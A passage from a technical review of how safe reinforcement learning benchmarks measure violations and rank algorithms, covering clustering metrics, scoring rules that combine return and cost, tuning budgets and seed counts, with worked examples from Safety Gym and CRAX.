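|---|---|---|---|
| Total unsafe steps | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Mean excess | 0 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| Share of episodes over the limit | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Size of violation | none | 225 | 25 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 25 | 250 | 50 |
| Average cost of the last 100 episodes | 25 | 25 | 0 |

All three runs have the same cost rate. Run A is best by both mean excess and share over the limit. B has a larger mean excess than C, but C goes over the limit five times as often as B. If all that matters is which policy to install at the end of training, C is easily the best choice.

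No measure can determine which run is best, because that depends on how harm adds up. If each unsafe step wears a joint a little, the three runs have done equal damage. If a robot can survive 50 unsafe steps in an episode but not 250, run B is by far the worst. If the only requirement is that the robot be safe after half an hour of careful practice, run C may be the best choice.

Run B's bad episodes might all come from one unchanging policy that goes wrong one time in ten. The expected cost of that policy is 25, so it is feasible throughout training, even though B has the highest mean excess. Run C's policy is infeasible for the whole first half. The mean excess and the share over the limit are computed from individual episodes, which makes them stricter than the usual constraint on average cost. Both standards are valid, but a benchmark that trains algorithms to meet the average constraint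 and scores them on single episodes should explain why.

For the same reason, it matters whether costs are averaged before or after subtracting the limit. Averaging first can never raise the measured excess, and it can remove it entirely. Averaging run B's costs over blocks of 20 episodes gives exactly 25 for every block, so the excess disappears. Run C still shows an excess of 12.5.

The row for the worst tenth of episodes is an example of *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance. For a share α of the episodes, it is

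CVaR_α = the average of C over episodes with C ≥ q,

where q is the cost that the worst α of the episodes reach or exceed. Eckel and colleagues report it for final policies with α = 0.5. On the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO's average cost was 8.28 and the average over its worse half was 12.00.

### How violations bunch together

None of the measures so far depends on when the unsafe steps occur within an episode. Eckel and colleagues argue that a long stay in a forbidden zone is more harmful than several short visits, and that brief crossings teach the agent more about where the boundary lies. In their illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is 8 in one and 3 in the other.

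Their measure, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* or EMCC, starts with each episode's longest run of unsafe steps, divided by the episode's length. A run of 8 steps in a 50-step episode gives 0.16. From each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, they keep only the highest value:

MCC = max over episodes in the batch of (longest unsafe run / episode length).

Training is then divided into thirds. The highest MCC values in each third, such as the top tenth, are averaged to give a score between 0 and 1. Scoring each third separately prevents good behaviour late in training from hiding bad behaviour early on.

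EMCC differs between the two algorithms that had the same cost rate on Circle2D. Only CPO ended with an unsafe policy, but its violations during training were shorter. Its EMCC fell from 0.47 in the first third of training to 0.31 in the second and 0.20 in the last. WCSAC's was 0.56, 0.57 and 0.50, so even late in training its worst episodes had unsafe runs of about 25 steps out of 50. CPO's values were lower even though each of its batches had ten episodes and each of WCSAC's had one, which biased the comparison against CPO because the maximum of ten values tends to be higher than a single value.

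A low EMCC does not by itself show that an algorithm is safe. TRPO-Lagrangian had one of the lowest late values on the same level, 0.19, because it had learned to cross the forbidden zone by the shortest route. Its final policy did this every time, with a cost of 9 against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which makes the problem clear.

Dividing by the episode's length helps when episodes can end early. A hopping robot that falls over after 100 steps has little time to accumulate cost, so a clumsy agent can look safer than a competent one. Eckel and colleagues found this with a hopping robot under a speed limit. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than another algorithm, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. However, the division can also make a short violation look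 worse than a long one. Five unsafe steps in a row in a 6-step episode score 0.83, while 400 in a row in a 1,000-step episode score 0.40.

Bunching can also happen across episodes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses a rolling window to find the worst stretch of a run. With v_k = 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and a window of W steps,

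PeakRisk = the largest value, over all times t, of (v_(t−W+1) + ... + v_t) / W.

The width of the window can change which run scores worst. Suppose the unsafe steps in the three constructed runs are evenly spaced within each episode. With W = 1,000, or one episode, PeakRisk is 0.025 for run A, 0.25 for run B and 0.05 for run C. With W = 100,000, or 100 episodes, run B falls to 0.025 and run C becomes the worst. The window should therefore match the period over which harm builds up, such as the time between inspections of the machine.

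Tomashevskiy applied PeakRisk to a simulated car that merges into changing traffic, with W = 1,000. He also measured the average violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after each change and between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. His full method had the lowest rate just after a change (0.044), but a simpler version that only blocks dangerous actions had the lowest PeakRisk (0.0335) and the lowest rate in the later period.

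These published figures don't fit the formulas, though. The simpler version's average rate in the 1,000 steps after a change was 0.051, which is higher than its PeakRisk, but an average over 1,000-step windows can't exceed the maximum over all such windows. The traffic also changed about every second step, so the 1,000 steps after one change contained roughly 500 others. PeakRisk is still a useful measure, but this experiment provides little evidence about which method is better.

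### Time to return to safety

When a policy has gone over the limit, it also matters how soon it recovers. Belouadah and colleagues compare the average cost in each epoch with the limit. If a violation begins at epoch s and the average cost is back within the limit at epoch e, then

time to safety = e − s.

They report time to safety together with *violation frequency*, the share of epochs over the limit, and *reward preservation*, which measures how much return the policy keeps while it recovers. A value near 1 means the policy loses very little return. A method that recovers quickly by making the robot stand still would do well on time to safety but badly on reward preservation.

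An epoch in these experiments is 20,000 steps, so a recovery time of a few epochs can still involve a lot of unsafe behaviour. With a four-legged robot, the method took between 3.6 and 5.3 epochs on average to recover, or about 73,000 to 105,000 steps, depending on how sharply the cost responded to changes in the policy. A simulator can run that many steps in moments, but a real robot that acts 20 times a second would need at least an hour.

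These measures also miss isolated accidents because they average over epochs. In the constructed example, each epoch has 20 episodes. Run B has two bad episodes in every epoch, so its epoch average is always exactly 25, its violation frequency is zero and it never needs to recover. Run C is over the limit for the first 25 of its 50 epochs, so its time to safety is 25.

Belouadah and colleagues start counting violation frequency only after 30% of training, which reduces run C's figure from 50% to 29%. This is reasonable for studying whether an algorithm stays stable near the limit, but it would be misleading as a measure of harm on a real machine because it leaves out the period when the agent has learned least. A run that never gets back within the limit has no recovery time. Leaving it out of the average would make the algorithm look better than it is, so a benchmark should report such runs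 separately.

### CRAX's two training-curve measures

*CRAX* measures both learning speed and excess cost by testing the policy at intervals during training. Let R(t) be the average return in these tests after t training steps and C(t) the average cost. Training runs from T_0 to T_1.

*Reward efficiency* is the area under the return curve, rescaled:

RewEff = [1 / (R* × (T_1 − T_0))] × ∫ R(t) dt,

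where R* is the best final return that any of the constrained algorithms achieved on the task. An algorithm whose return climbs in a straight line from zero to R* scores 0.5. One that climbs to R* in the first tenth of training and stays there scores 0.95. CRAX leaves the unconstrained baseline out of R*, because its high return would push every constrained algorithm towards zero on tasks where safety is expensive.

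The score therefore depends on which algorithms are compared. Adding a stronger algorithm would raise R* and lower the other algorithms' scores, so scores from different studies aren't comparable. The definition also allows the algorithm that sets R* to exceed the cost limit.

*Cumulative violation* is the area between the cost curve and the limit, counting only the parts above the limit:

CumViol = [1 / (d × (T_1 − T_0))] × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt.

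A score of 0.5 means that, on average over training, the cost exceeded the limit by half the limit. Run C scores exactly 0.5 because its cost is 25 above the limit of 25 for half of training. Run A scores zero, and run B scores zero or close to it if each test averages over enough episodes to smooth out its accidents.

Measuring violations during training reveals some that a table of final results would miss. *CRAX* examined four constrained algorithms this way in the Humanoid Velocity task, where a humanoid has to run below a speed limit. All four met the limit by the end, but three broke it during training, and one of those three had an average excess larger than the limit itself.

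Because the curves come from tests, cumulative violation doesn't meet Ray and colleagues' standard of counting everything the agent did. It shows how unsafe the policy was at each checkpoint, which differs slightly from how much harm the agent caused while learning. The cost rate or total cost, calculated from the training steps, would measure that harm.

### What to record

The final cost and the share of test episodes over the limit are a sensible minimum for a policy that stops learning before anyone uses it. A benchmark for agents that will learn on a real machine should report the total cost, the cost rate, and at least one measure of how violations cluster, using a window or block length that suits the machine.

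Most of these measures need only the cost and length of each episode, in order, but EMCC and PeakRisk need the cost at every step. A binary cost takes one bit per step, so the record for a run of 500 million steps, the length *CRAX* uses, takes about 63 megabytes. Anyone with that record can recalculate the results under a different limit or window without retraining the agent.

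## Combining performance and safety into one ranking

A benchmark that records return and violations has at least two numbers for each algorithm. Ranking the algorithms requires a *scoring rule*, a formula or procedure that turns those numbers into an order. On the original Safety Gym results, any of three algorithms can come first, depending on which reasonable-sounding rule is used.

### Safety Gym's results on a common scale

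Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms in the 18 Safety Gym environments that have a cost, with three training runs in each. The algorithms were the unconstrained baselines PPO and TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. CPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 in nearly every environment because of approximation errors.

Returns in some tasks are several times as large as in others, so a plain average would mostly reflect the tasks with big numbers. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each result by PPO's result in the same environment:

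normalised return = J_r / J_r,PPO

normalised cost rate = ρ_c / ρ_c,PPO.

On their scale for violations, 0 means that the final policy met the limit and 1 means that it went as far over as PPO did. The averages over all 54 training runs were:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
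| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

These figures date from 2019 and come from algorithms that Ray and colleagues tuned by hand, so they are a poor guide to which algorithm is best today. They are still useful for testing scoring rules because the whole comparison fits in one small table. Ray and colleagues did not publish an overall ranking, so the rankings below are new calculations from their averages.

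Normalising solves the problem of units, but it also makes the weight of safety relative to return vary between environments. Suppose the baseline, PPO, exceeds the limit by 40 unsafe steps in one environment and by 200 in another. An algorithm that exceeds it by 20 steps in both has a normalised violation of 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The same number of excess unsafe steps counts for less where the baseline has more of them, which tends to be in environments with more hazards.

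A weak baseline distorts returns as well. If PPO learns a task badly and has a return of 30, another algorithm with a return of 72 has a normalised return of 2.4. That one result can make up for poor returns in several other environments.

*SafeOR-Gym* compares algorithms with the best safe policy, which is a better reference point than a policy that ignores safety. Most of its problems involve no chance, so an optimisation solver can calculate the highest reward that any policy could earn while obeying every constraint. The paper treats a problem as reasonably solved if an algorithm's reward is within 35% of that optimum and its violation is below 25. No solver can calculate this optimum for a simulated robot in a room that changes every episode.

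### Feasible policies first

The simplest rule ranks every algorithm that meets the cost limit above every algorithm that doesn't, and uses return to order the ones that do. *CRAX* counts wins this way. The rule follows from the definition of constrained reinforcement learning, in which a policy that breaks the limit is not a solution. It needs no weight to balance return against cost, and no amount of return can make up for a violation.

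A strict zero-violation rule produces no winner on the Safety Gym averages, because all five algorithms have a violation above zero. Ray and colleagues ask only that the average be zero or "within noise of zero", and some tolerance is necessary because noise can only push this measure up. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and three runs have final costs of 23, 25 and 27. Their average cost meets the limit, but their excesses are 0, 0 and 2, which average 0.67. If PPO is 40 over the limit, dividing 0.67 by 40 gives a normalised violation of 0.017, almost the same as TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.018.

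The average would also be 0.018 in a much worse case, where 53 of the 54 runs met the limit and one was nearly as unsafe as PPO. A benchmark should therefore check feasibility separately in each environment before averaging.

With a tolerance of 0.05, both Lagrangian methods pass, and TRPO-Lagrangian comes first with a third of PPO's return. The rule doesn't specify how to order the algorithms that fail. CPO comes last if they are ranked by return, but third if they are ranked by violation.

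The rule also favours policies that are safe because they do very little. On the six environments with Doggo, the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had an average normalised return of 0.0. It still ranks above PPO, which learned to walk but exceeded the cost limit. A benchmark could prevent this by requiring a minimum return as well as a maximum cost.

### Safety tiers

A tiered ranking uses several cost limits instead of one. A benchmark might put policies with an average cost of up to 25 in the top tier, those with up to 50 in the middle tier and the rest at the bottom, then sort each tier by return. A policy that slightly exceeds the first limit then ranks above one that far exceeds it, and readers can see roughly how safe each entry is. Some public competitions do something similar.

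The drawback of tiers is that an algorithm's rank can change abruptly at each boundary. Suppose the top tier on Safety Gym ends at a normalised violation of 0.05 and the middle tier at 0.6. CPO, at 0.593, is the only algorithm in the middle tier and ranks third. If the middle tier ends at 0.55 instead, CPO falls into the bottom tier with TRPO and PPO and ranks last, because it has the lowest return of the three. Boundaries are easier to defend when they match something physical, such as the speeds at which a collision bruises a person or breaks a bone.

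### Return minus weighted violation

A weighted score has no cliffs:

score = normalised return − w × normalised violation.

The weight w states how much return one unit of violation cancels. An algorithm that halves its violations gets credit for it even if it is still over the limit, which is useful when no algorithm is safe yet. Two algorithms A and B tie when

w = (return of A − return of B) / (violation of A − violation of B).

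For TRPO and CPO, this is (1.094 − 0.784) / (1.132 − 0.593) = 0.58. For CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, it is (0.784 − 0.331) / (0.593 − 0.018) = 0.79. So TRPO ranks first for any weight below about 0.58, CPO from there to about 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian above that. With w = 0, the score is just the return.

PPO never ranks first, because it beats TRPO only if w is above 0.71 and beats CPO only if w is below 0.53. This is odd because no other algorithm is better than PPO on both performance and safety. PPO offers a compromise between TRPO and CPO, but one of those two always has a higher weighted score.

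The weights at which the lead changes also depend on the robot:

| Environments | First at low weights | First at middle weights | First at high weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | TRPO, below 0.58 | CPO, 0.58 to 0.79 | TRPO-Lagrangian, above 0.79 |
| Point (6) | TRPO, below 0.69 | CPO, 0.69 to 1.30 | TRPO-Lagrangian, above 1.30 |
| Car (6) | TRPO, below 0.66 | CPO, 0.66 to 1.18 | PPO-Lagrangian, above 1.18 |
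| Doggo (6) | PPO, below 0.96 | none | TRPO-Lagrangian, above 0.96 |

With w = 1, which might look neutral, CPO ranks first on both Point and Car, but TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first overall. CPO loses the overall lead because of Doggo, where it had a lower return and a larger violation than PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian was safe on Doggo but barely moved it, with a return of 0.054. The overall winner at w = 1 therefore depends on whether a benchmark includes a robot that none of the constrained algorithms could make walk safely.

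These thresholds are also sensitive to errors in measured return. If CPO's average return had been 8% lower, no weight would have ranked it first on the full set, and three runs per environment are too few to rule out an error of that size.

SafeOR-Gym avoids committing to one weight. It scores each algorithm as

α × normalised reward − (1 − α) × normalised violation

for 101 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1, and names the algorithm that is best over the largest share of them. On the Safety Gym averages, TRPO-Lagrangian would win, since it is best for every α below 0.56. The sweep shows how robust a winner is, but spacing α evenly is also a choice. Half of the range corresponds to w above 1, so safe algorithms have an advantage from the start. SafeOR-Gym warns of a bias in the other direction too, because normalising can shrink large differences in violation and so favour algorithms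 with high reward.

### Return multiplied by a safety factor

In a multiplied score, the return counts in full only if the policy is safe:

score = normalised return × safety factor,

where the factor is 1 for a policy within the limit and falls towards 0 as violations grow. The appeal is that an algorithm has to do well on both measures. One that does nothing scores zero however safe it is, and a very unsafe one scores close to zero however much return it earns.

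The difficulty is choosing how fast the factor should fall. With v as the normalised violation, three plausible factors give three different winners on the Safety Gym averages:

| Algorithm | Factor 1/(1 + v) | Factor e^(−v) | Factor max(0, 1 − v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | **0.513** | 0.353 | 0 |
| PPO | 0.500 | 0.368 | 0 |
| CPO | 0.492 | **0.433** | 0.319 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.325 | 0.325 | **0.325** |
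| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 |

With a weighted score, readers can at least see the trade-off as a single number. Here the trade-off is implicit in the shape of a curve, and few readers would guess that the first column favors the least safe algorithm.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) multiplies a software agent's task score by the average of how well it follows the rules for using tools, accessing resources and passing on information. Averaging makes this penalty lenient, because an agent that broke every rule about passing on information but followed all the others would still keep two thirds of its task score.

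The factor can also be applied to each episode before averaging. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) note that it is generally unclear whether more reward justifies a slightly higher cost. They propose the *safe goal count*, which counts the training episodes in which the agent reaches its goal and stays within the cost limit.

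Counting the episodes in which a robot reaches its goal safely shows how often success and safety occur together, which separate averages can't show. Suppose a robot reaches its goal in half of its episodes and is safe in half. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.25, but if the robot is safe only when it stands still, its safe goal count is zero. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, measures the same problem by reporting the share of all episodes in which the robot succeeds at the task but breaks a safety rule.

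Girstl and colleagues consider it an advantage that extreme outliers cannot distort the safe goal count. This is also a weakness for measuring safety, because under their cost limit of 5, episodes with costs of 6 and 600 both score zero.

Multiplied scores also fail when returns are negative. In several SafeOR-Gym problems, the reward is minus the operating cost. A policy with a return of −100 and a safety factor of 0.5 would score −50, so breaking the rules would improve its score. A benchmark would first have to shift the returns so that none is negative, and the size of the shift would affect the ranking.

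### Dominance without a single rank

The most cautious rule ranks algorithm A above algorithm B only if A *dominates* B, meaning that A is better on either performance or safety and no worse on the other. If neither dominates, the benchmark leaves them unranked. Nobody has to choose a weight for violation, because if A dominates B, A has the higher weighted score for every positive weight.

On Safety Gym's return and violation, dominance removes only PPO-Lagrangian, because TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return and a smaller violation. No algorithm dominates any of the other four, including PPO.

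Adding cost rate, the measure of harm during training, removes even that result. PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised cost rate of 0.245, slightly below TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.265, so it was safer while learning but earned less return. Ray and colleagues' procedure takes the algorithms that approximately meet the limit and compares them by dominance on return and cost rate. It leaves the two Lagrangian methods unranked, although the 0.02 gap in cost rate may well be noise. If all three measures count, none of the five algorithms dominates any other. Adding a measure can only make dominance rarer between algorithms that differ, so a benchmark with many safety measures may end up with no ranking.

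Dominance works better as a filter. SafeOR-Gym first removes the dominated algorithms and then applies its sweep of weights to the rest. It also reports how often each algorithm was feasible, undominated and best in the sweep. TRPO-Lagrangian led on all three measures, as it was feasible in 5 environments, undominated in 7 and best in 3. The order of the other algorithms depended on the measure. CPO was feasible in more environments than the Lagrangian version of SAC (4 versus 2), but undominated in fewer (1 versus 4) and best in fewer (0 versus 2).

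### Penalties in training and penalties in ranking

The weight in a scoring rule affects only how a finished policy compares with others. It is separate from the penalty that an algorithm may apply to itself during training, which changes what the agent does.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained the SAC algorithm with either a low or a high penalty to steer a simple simulated vehicle along a winding path that in places left the permitted lane. With the low penalty, the vehicle's typical sideways error was 0.53 metres, but only 1.8% of test episodes were safe. With the high penalty, every episode was safe, but the error rose to 1.11 metres. They compared the policies by tracking error and the share of safe episodes, without using the training penalties.

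Rankings need a separate formula from the one used in training because training penalties are not comparable. A Lagrangian method keeps changing its penalty weight during training, so its penalised returns cannot be compared with each other or with another algorithm's. The training and ranking formulas can also take different forms. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward during training by a factor that shrinks as violations grow. They interpret their Safety-Gymnasium results using the original return and cost, checking the cost limit first and then comparing returns.

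Some environments already include a safety penalty in their reward. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) says that in tasks with several agents, the reward often combines progress on the task with a deduction for events such as collisions. It reports both this combined score and a separate violation rate from test episodes. A benchmark that subtracted a weighted violation from such a reward would count each collision twice. The benchmark should remove the built-in penalty before scoring, or at least record task progress and the penalty separately.

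If a benchmark publishes its ranking weight w, entrants can train an ordinary algorithm on the scoring formula itself, so that the penalty used for ranking is also the penalty used in training. This is legitimate, but the benchmark then measures how well algorithms maximise one particular mixture of return and safety, which may differ from how well they can meet a safety limit.

### Can a safety requirement determine the weight?

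Ray and colleagues prefer limits to weights because a designer cannot convert a safety requirement into the correct weight before training. The correct weight depends on how much more return a policy could gain if the cost limit were slightly higher. In a new task, nobody knows this until someone has trained good policies on either side of the limit, and by then the weight is no longer needed.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning in general. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. A Lagrangian method, which takes the 70% target as an input, produced that average with 15 of the 20 step sizes tried. Its accuracy at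 the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a weight that worked, but each attempt takes another training run.

This is strong evidence about training but weaker evidence about ranking. A benchmark can recalculate its scores for a thousand weights without retraining anything, so the effort of finding a weight is no longer an objection to using one in a ranking.

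Other parts of the argument do carry over. Ramirez and colleagues show that in some problems no weight leads to the right answer. Their example minimises cos x with a limit on sin x, for x between 0 and 90 degrees. Any weight below 1 leads to 90 degrees, which ignores the limit, and any weight above 1 leads to 0 degrees, which gives up all performance. The correct answer lies between the two. PPO is in a similar position in the Safety Gym ranking. In ideal reinforcement learning, an agent can reach the missing compromises by choosing at random between policies, like the robot that took the direct route one time in ten. A leaderboard compares fixed entries, so those compromises are still missing.

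Ramirez and colleagues also argue that it is easier to hold people to a limit than to a weight. Raising the permitted cost from 25 to 40 visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a weight from 0.8 to 0.5 can look like routine tuning. On Safety Gym, lowering the weight by that amount would move TRPO, the least safe algorithm, from last place to first.

A weight is easier to judge when it is converted into the events it trades off. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this for published reward functions by calculating how many kilometres of driving make up for one collision. For one function, it was 0.11 kilometres, so a car that crashed every 110 metres would break even. The same calculation works for Safety Gym. Suppose PPO has a return of 20 and exceeds the limit by 40 steps. At w = 0.79, where CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian tie, about 9 extra points of return then make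 up for 23 extra unsafe steps per episode.

### Near misses and disasters

A cost limit does not distinguish small violations from large ones. With a limit of 25, a policy with an average cost of 26 fails just as one with 260 does, while a policy with 24 passes.

In Yun and colleagues' second experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop without rising above 3 metres. SAC with a high penalty was safe in 99.9% of 10,000 test episodes, and its worst violation was 4 millimetres. With a low penalty, it was safe in 47.3% of episodes and rose as much as 62 centimetres too high. Yun and colleagues chose the best method from among those with 100% safety, which excluded both versions. Among the safe or nearly safe policies, the high-penalty version had the second-lowest position error, after their own method.

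When an algorithm's cost is close to the limit, chance can decide whether it passes. Milosevic and colleagues report that one of their algorithms became feasible in Point Goal after 3 million steps, with a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4 against a limit of 25. Another set of training runs could easily have exceeded the limit.

Ramirez and colleagues accept part of this objection. They agree that a hard limit can separate policies more sharply than the problem justifies, and recommend asking first whether the quantity is a requirement or a preference. With a real concrete ceiling, 4 millimetres may be the difference between flying and crashing, so ranking feasible policies first is right. But Ray and colleagues chose Safety Gym's limit of 25 for their experiments, and nothing special happens at the 26th unsafe step. A ranking that depends on such a limit should at least report how far each algorithm exceeded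 it.

A benchmark can measure the severity of violations and still keep a pass mark. SafeVLA-Bench reports the share of episodes that obey every applicable rule. It also reports a severity index, which scores the worst violation in each episode from 0 to 1 and averages the scores across all episodes. Dividing the index by the share of unsafe episodes gives the average severity of the unsafe ones. Two robots that each break a rule in 10% of episodes can therefore have very different severity scores.

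Squaring the excess is another option. An excess of 1 then counts as 1 and an excess of 100 counts as 10,000, so near misses cost little and disasters cost a great deal. The price is that a slight violation almost always pays. Belouadah and colleagues point out that smooth penalties of this kind generally match the original limit exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. To see why, suppose each unit of cost above the limit earns 2 points of return, and the score deducts ρ times the square of the excess x:

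change in score = 2x − ρx².

The score is largest when the policy exceeds the limit by x = 1/ρ. This excess is 1 when ρ = 1 and 0.1 when ρ = 10, but no finite ρ brings it to zero. If the score deducts ρx instead, any ρ above 2 makes it best to stay within the limit. Benchmark designers who want to be lenient towards small violations without encouraging them can add the two deductions together.

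## Running a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs rules that are set before anyone sees results, and enough training and testing to show that the winner didn't win by luck. The steps below are in the order a benchmark designer has to take them.

### Fix the rules before training

The designer should write down the tasks, the cost limit, the length of training and the scoring rule before the first run. Otherwise a researcher can try several rules and report the one that favours a new algorithm, perhaps without noticing.

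The choice of tasks alone can decide the winner. Ray and colleagues recommend six of their 18 environments to researchers with little computing power. If the score is return minus half the violation, TRPO leads CPO across all 18 (0.53 to 0.49) but trails it across the six (0.70 to 0.73). Omi, Bae and colleagues found the same problem in algorithms that learn from recorded data (*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, 2026). They drew thousands of random subsets from a suite of 57 datasets. With 10 to 15 datasets in a subset, the overall winner lost first place 21% to 25% of the time. They did not score safety, but there is no obvious reason why safety rankings would be more stable.

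A fair comparison also has to specify whether equal training means equal steps or equal time. *CRAX* gave PPO and SAC 500 million steps each on Reacher Reach, a task for a simulated arm. SAC learned from each step about 16 times and took 41 minutes, while PPO took 13 minutes. Equal steps are the better standard if the agent will learn on a real machine, where every step carries some risk.

The scoring rule has to handle costs close to the limit, which are common because constrained algorithms aim for the limit and tend to land on it. On level 1 of Point Goal in *CRAX*, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 but failed with a cost of 25.1, while PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. The typical margin of error on that task was about 5%, or more than 1 unit of cost, so chance could easily have reversed the result.

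A stricter rule would count an algorithm as safe only if the whole 95% interval for its cost is below the limit. Entrants could then leave some room under the limit of 25 by training to a lower one, such as 22.

### Give every algorithm the same tuning budget

Every reinforcement learning algorithm has settings, called *hyperparameters*, that a person chooses before training. The main results in *CRAX* use settings based on the defaults of Brax, an earlier simulator. Those defaults suit robots that walk or run without constraints. FOCOPS led comfortably on level 1 of Point Push with these settings.

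A separate experiment varied one setting at a time, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. One setting was PPO's *clip*, which limits how far a single update can change the policy. A clip of 0.3 removes the incentive to make a good action more than 30% more likely in one update, and a clip of 0.1 lowers that threshold to 10%. Three of the algorithms use the clip: PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID (which adjusts its penalty weight more smoothly) and P3O (which raises its penalty while the agent is over the limit).

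| Algorithm | Reward, clip 0.3 | Cost, clip 0.3 | Reward, clip 0.1 | Cost, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 24.6 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 25.2 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 25.3 | 82.1 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 | 24.2 | does not use it | does not use it |

Lowering the clip more than doubled the reward of all three and raised it above that of FOCOPS. A researcher who made a trivial change to PPO-Lagrangian and tuned only the new version could have reported a threefold improvement.

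The new ranking isn't settled either. At the lower clip, only PPO-Lagrangian is within the cost limit of 25. Tuning also improves FOCOPS. In longer runs of 500 million steps, lowering one of its settings raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0. Three seeds are too few to tell whether a reward of 81 is really better than 71 on this task.

The usual remedy is to tune every algorithm with the same number of trials. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) asks researchers to try at least the same number of hyperparameter combinations for each algorithm, and *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) adds that they should search the same range of values for any hyperparameter that algorithms share. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials per algorithm and dataset. Most of the improvement on their robot and navigation tasks came within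 that number, although the algorithms' ranking took longer to stabilise. Equal numbers of trials are still not perfectly fair, since 50 trials cover three hyperparameters much better than eight. Ray and colleagues warned readers not to take their hand-tuned results as the best that each type of algorithm could do.

In a safety benchmark, researchers should tune with the same scoring rule they use for ranking. Tuning for reward alone would pick P3O from the table, although its cost is over the limit.

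The final results need seeds that were not used for tuning. Suppose 50 hyperparameter settings are equally good and each gets three training runs. By luck alone, the highest average will be about 1.3 single-run standard deviations above the true one. Luck can also produce a low safety cost, so an algorithm can look safer after tuning than it is. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* recommends at least five seeds for tuning and a separate set for the final results.

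Using more seeds in the final comparison can't make up for poorly chosen hyperparameters. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments, each using three seeds to choose hyperparameters and 250 to compare the algorithms. Only about 40% ranked the algorithms correctly. Most of the errors involved two algorithms that were hard to tell apart, so comparisons between algorithms with clearer differences would be correct more often.

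On a real robot, each trial also does damage. The total cost of training should then include the tuning runs.

### Choose the number of seeds

Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment in Safety Gym. To find out how many a benchmark needs, *CRAX* (June 2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of its eight level 1 tasks. It measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, averaged over the algorithms and over reward and cost. The half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly as more seeds were added.

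The standard formula explains why the first few seeds help so much. For n training runs, the interval is

mean ± t × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation between runs. The multiplier t is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten, because a few runs give a poor estimate of s as well as of the mean.

With a half-width of 40%, a measured reward of 50 is compatible with anything from 30 to 70. At three seeds, the algorithms' intervals overlapped for most of training, so their order was unclear. Ten seeds, the number CRAX uses for its main results, reduced the half-width to about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle. On Point Push and two other tasks, it was still about 30%.

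A narrow interval can also be wrong. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. The published tables seem to contain another case. PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 100.2 on level 1 of Reacher Reach with ten seeds, but 56.8 in a three-seed experiment with apparently the same settings and length of training.

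*Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) recommends at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and task. It found that with few seeds, bootstrap intervals, which researchers calculate by resampling their results, miss the true value too often. CRAX's finding that the intervals narrow little after five seeds doesn't contradict this, because CRAX measured their width rather than how often they contain the true value.

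Running one hundred seeds would take about five months even with CRAX, which runs its simulator on a graphics processor. Its full evaluation, with a tenth as many seeds, took two weeks on one processor. That same evaluation would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. Ten seeds are a reasonable minimum, with more for algorithms whose results are close.

If the budget doesn't cover both, tuning should usually come before extra seeds. Omi and colleagues found that results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of their algorithm and dataset combinations. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

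A benchmark should also report how many training runs ended within the limit, because an average over seeds can hide one unsafe policy.

### Test on unseen layouts

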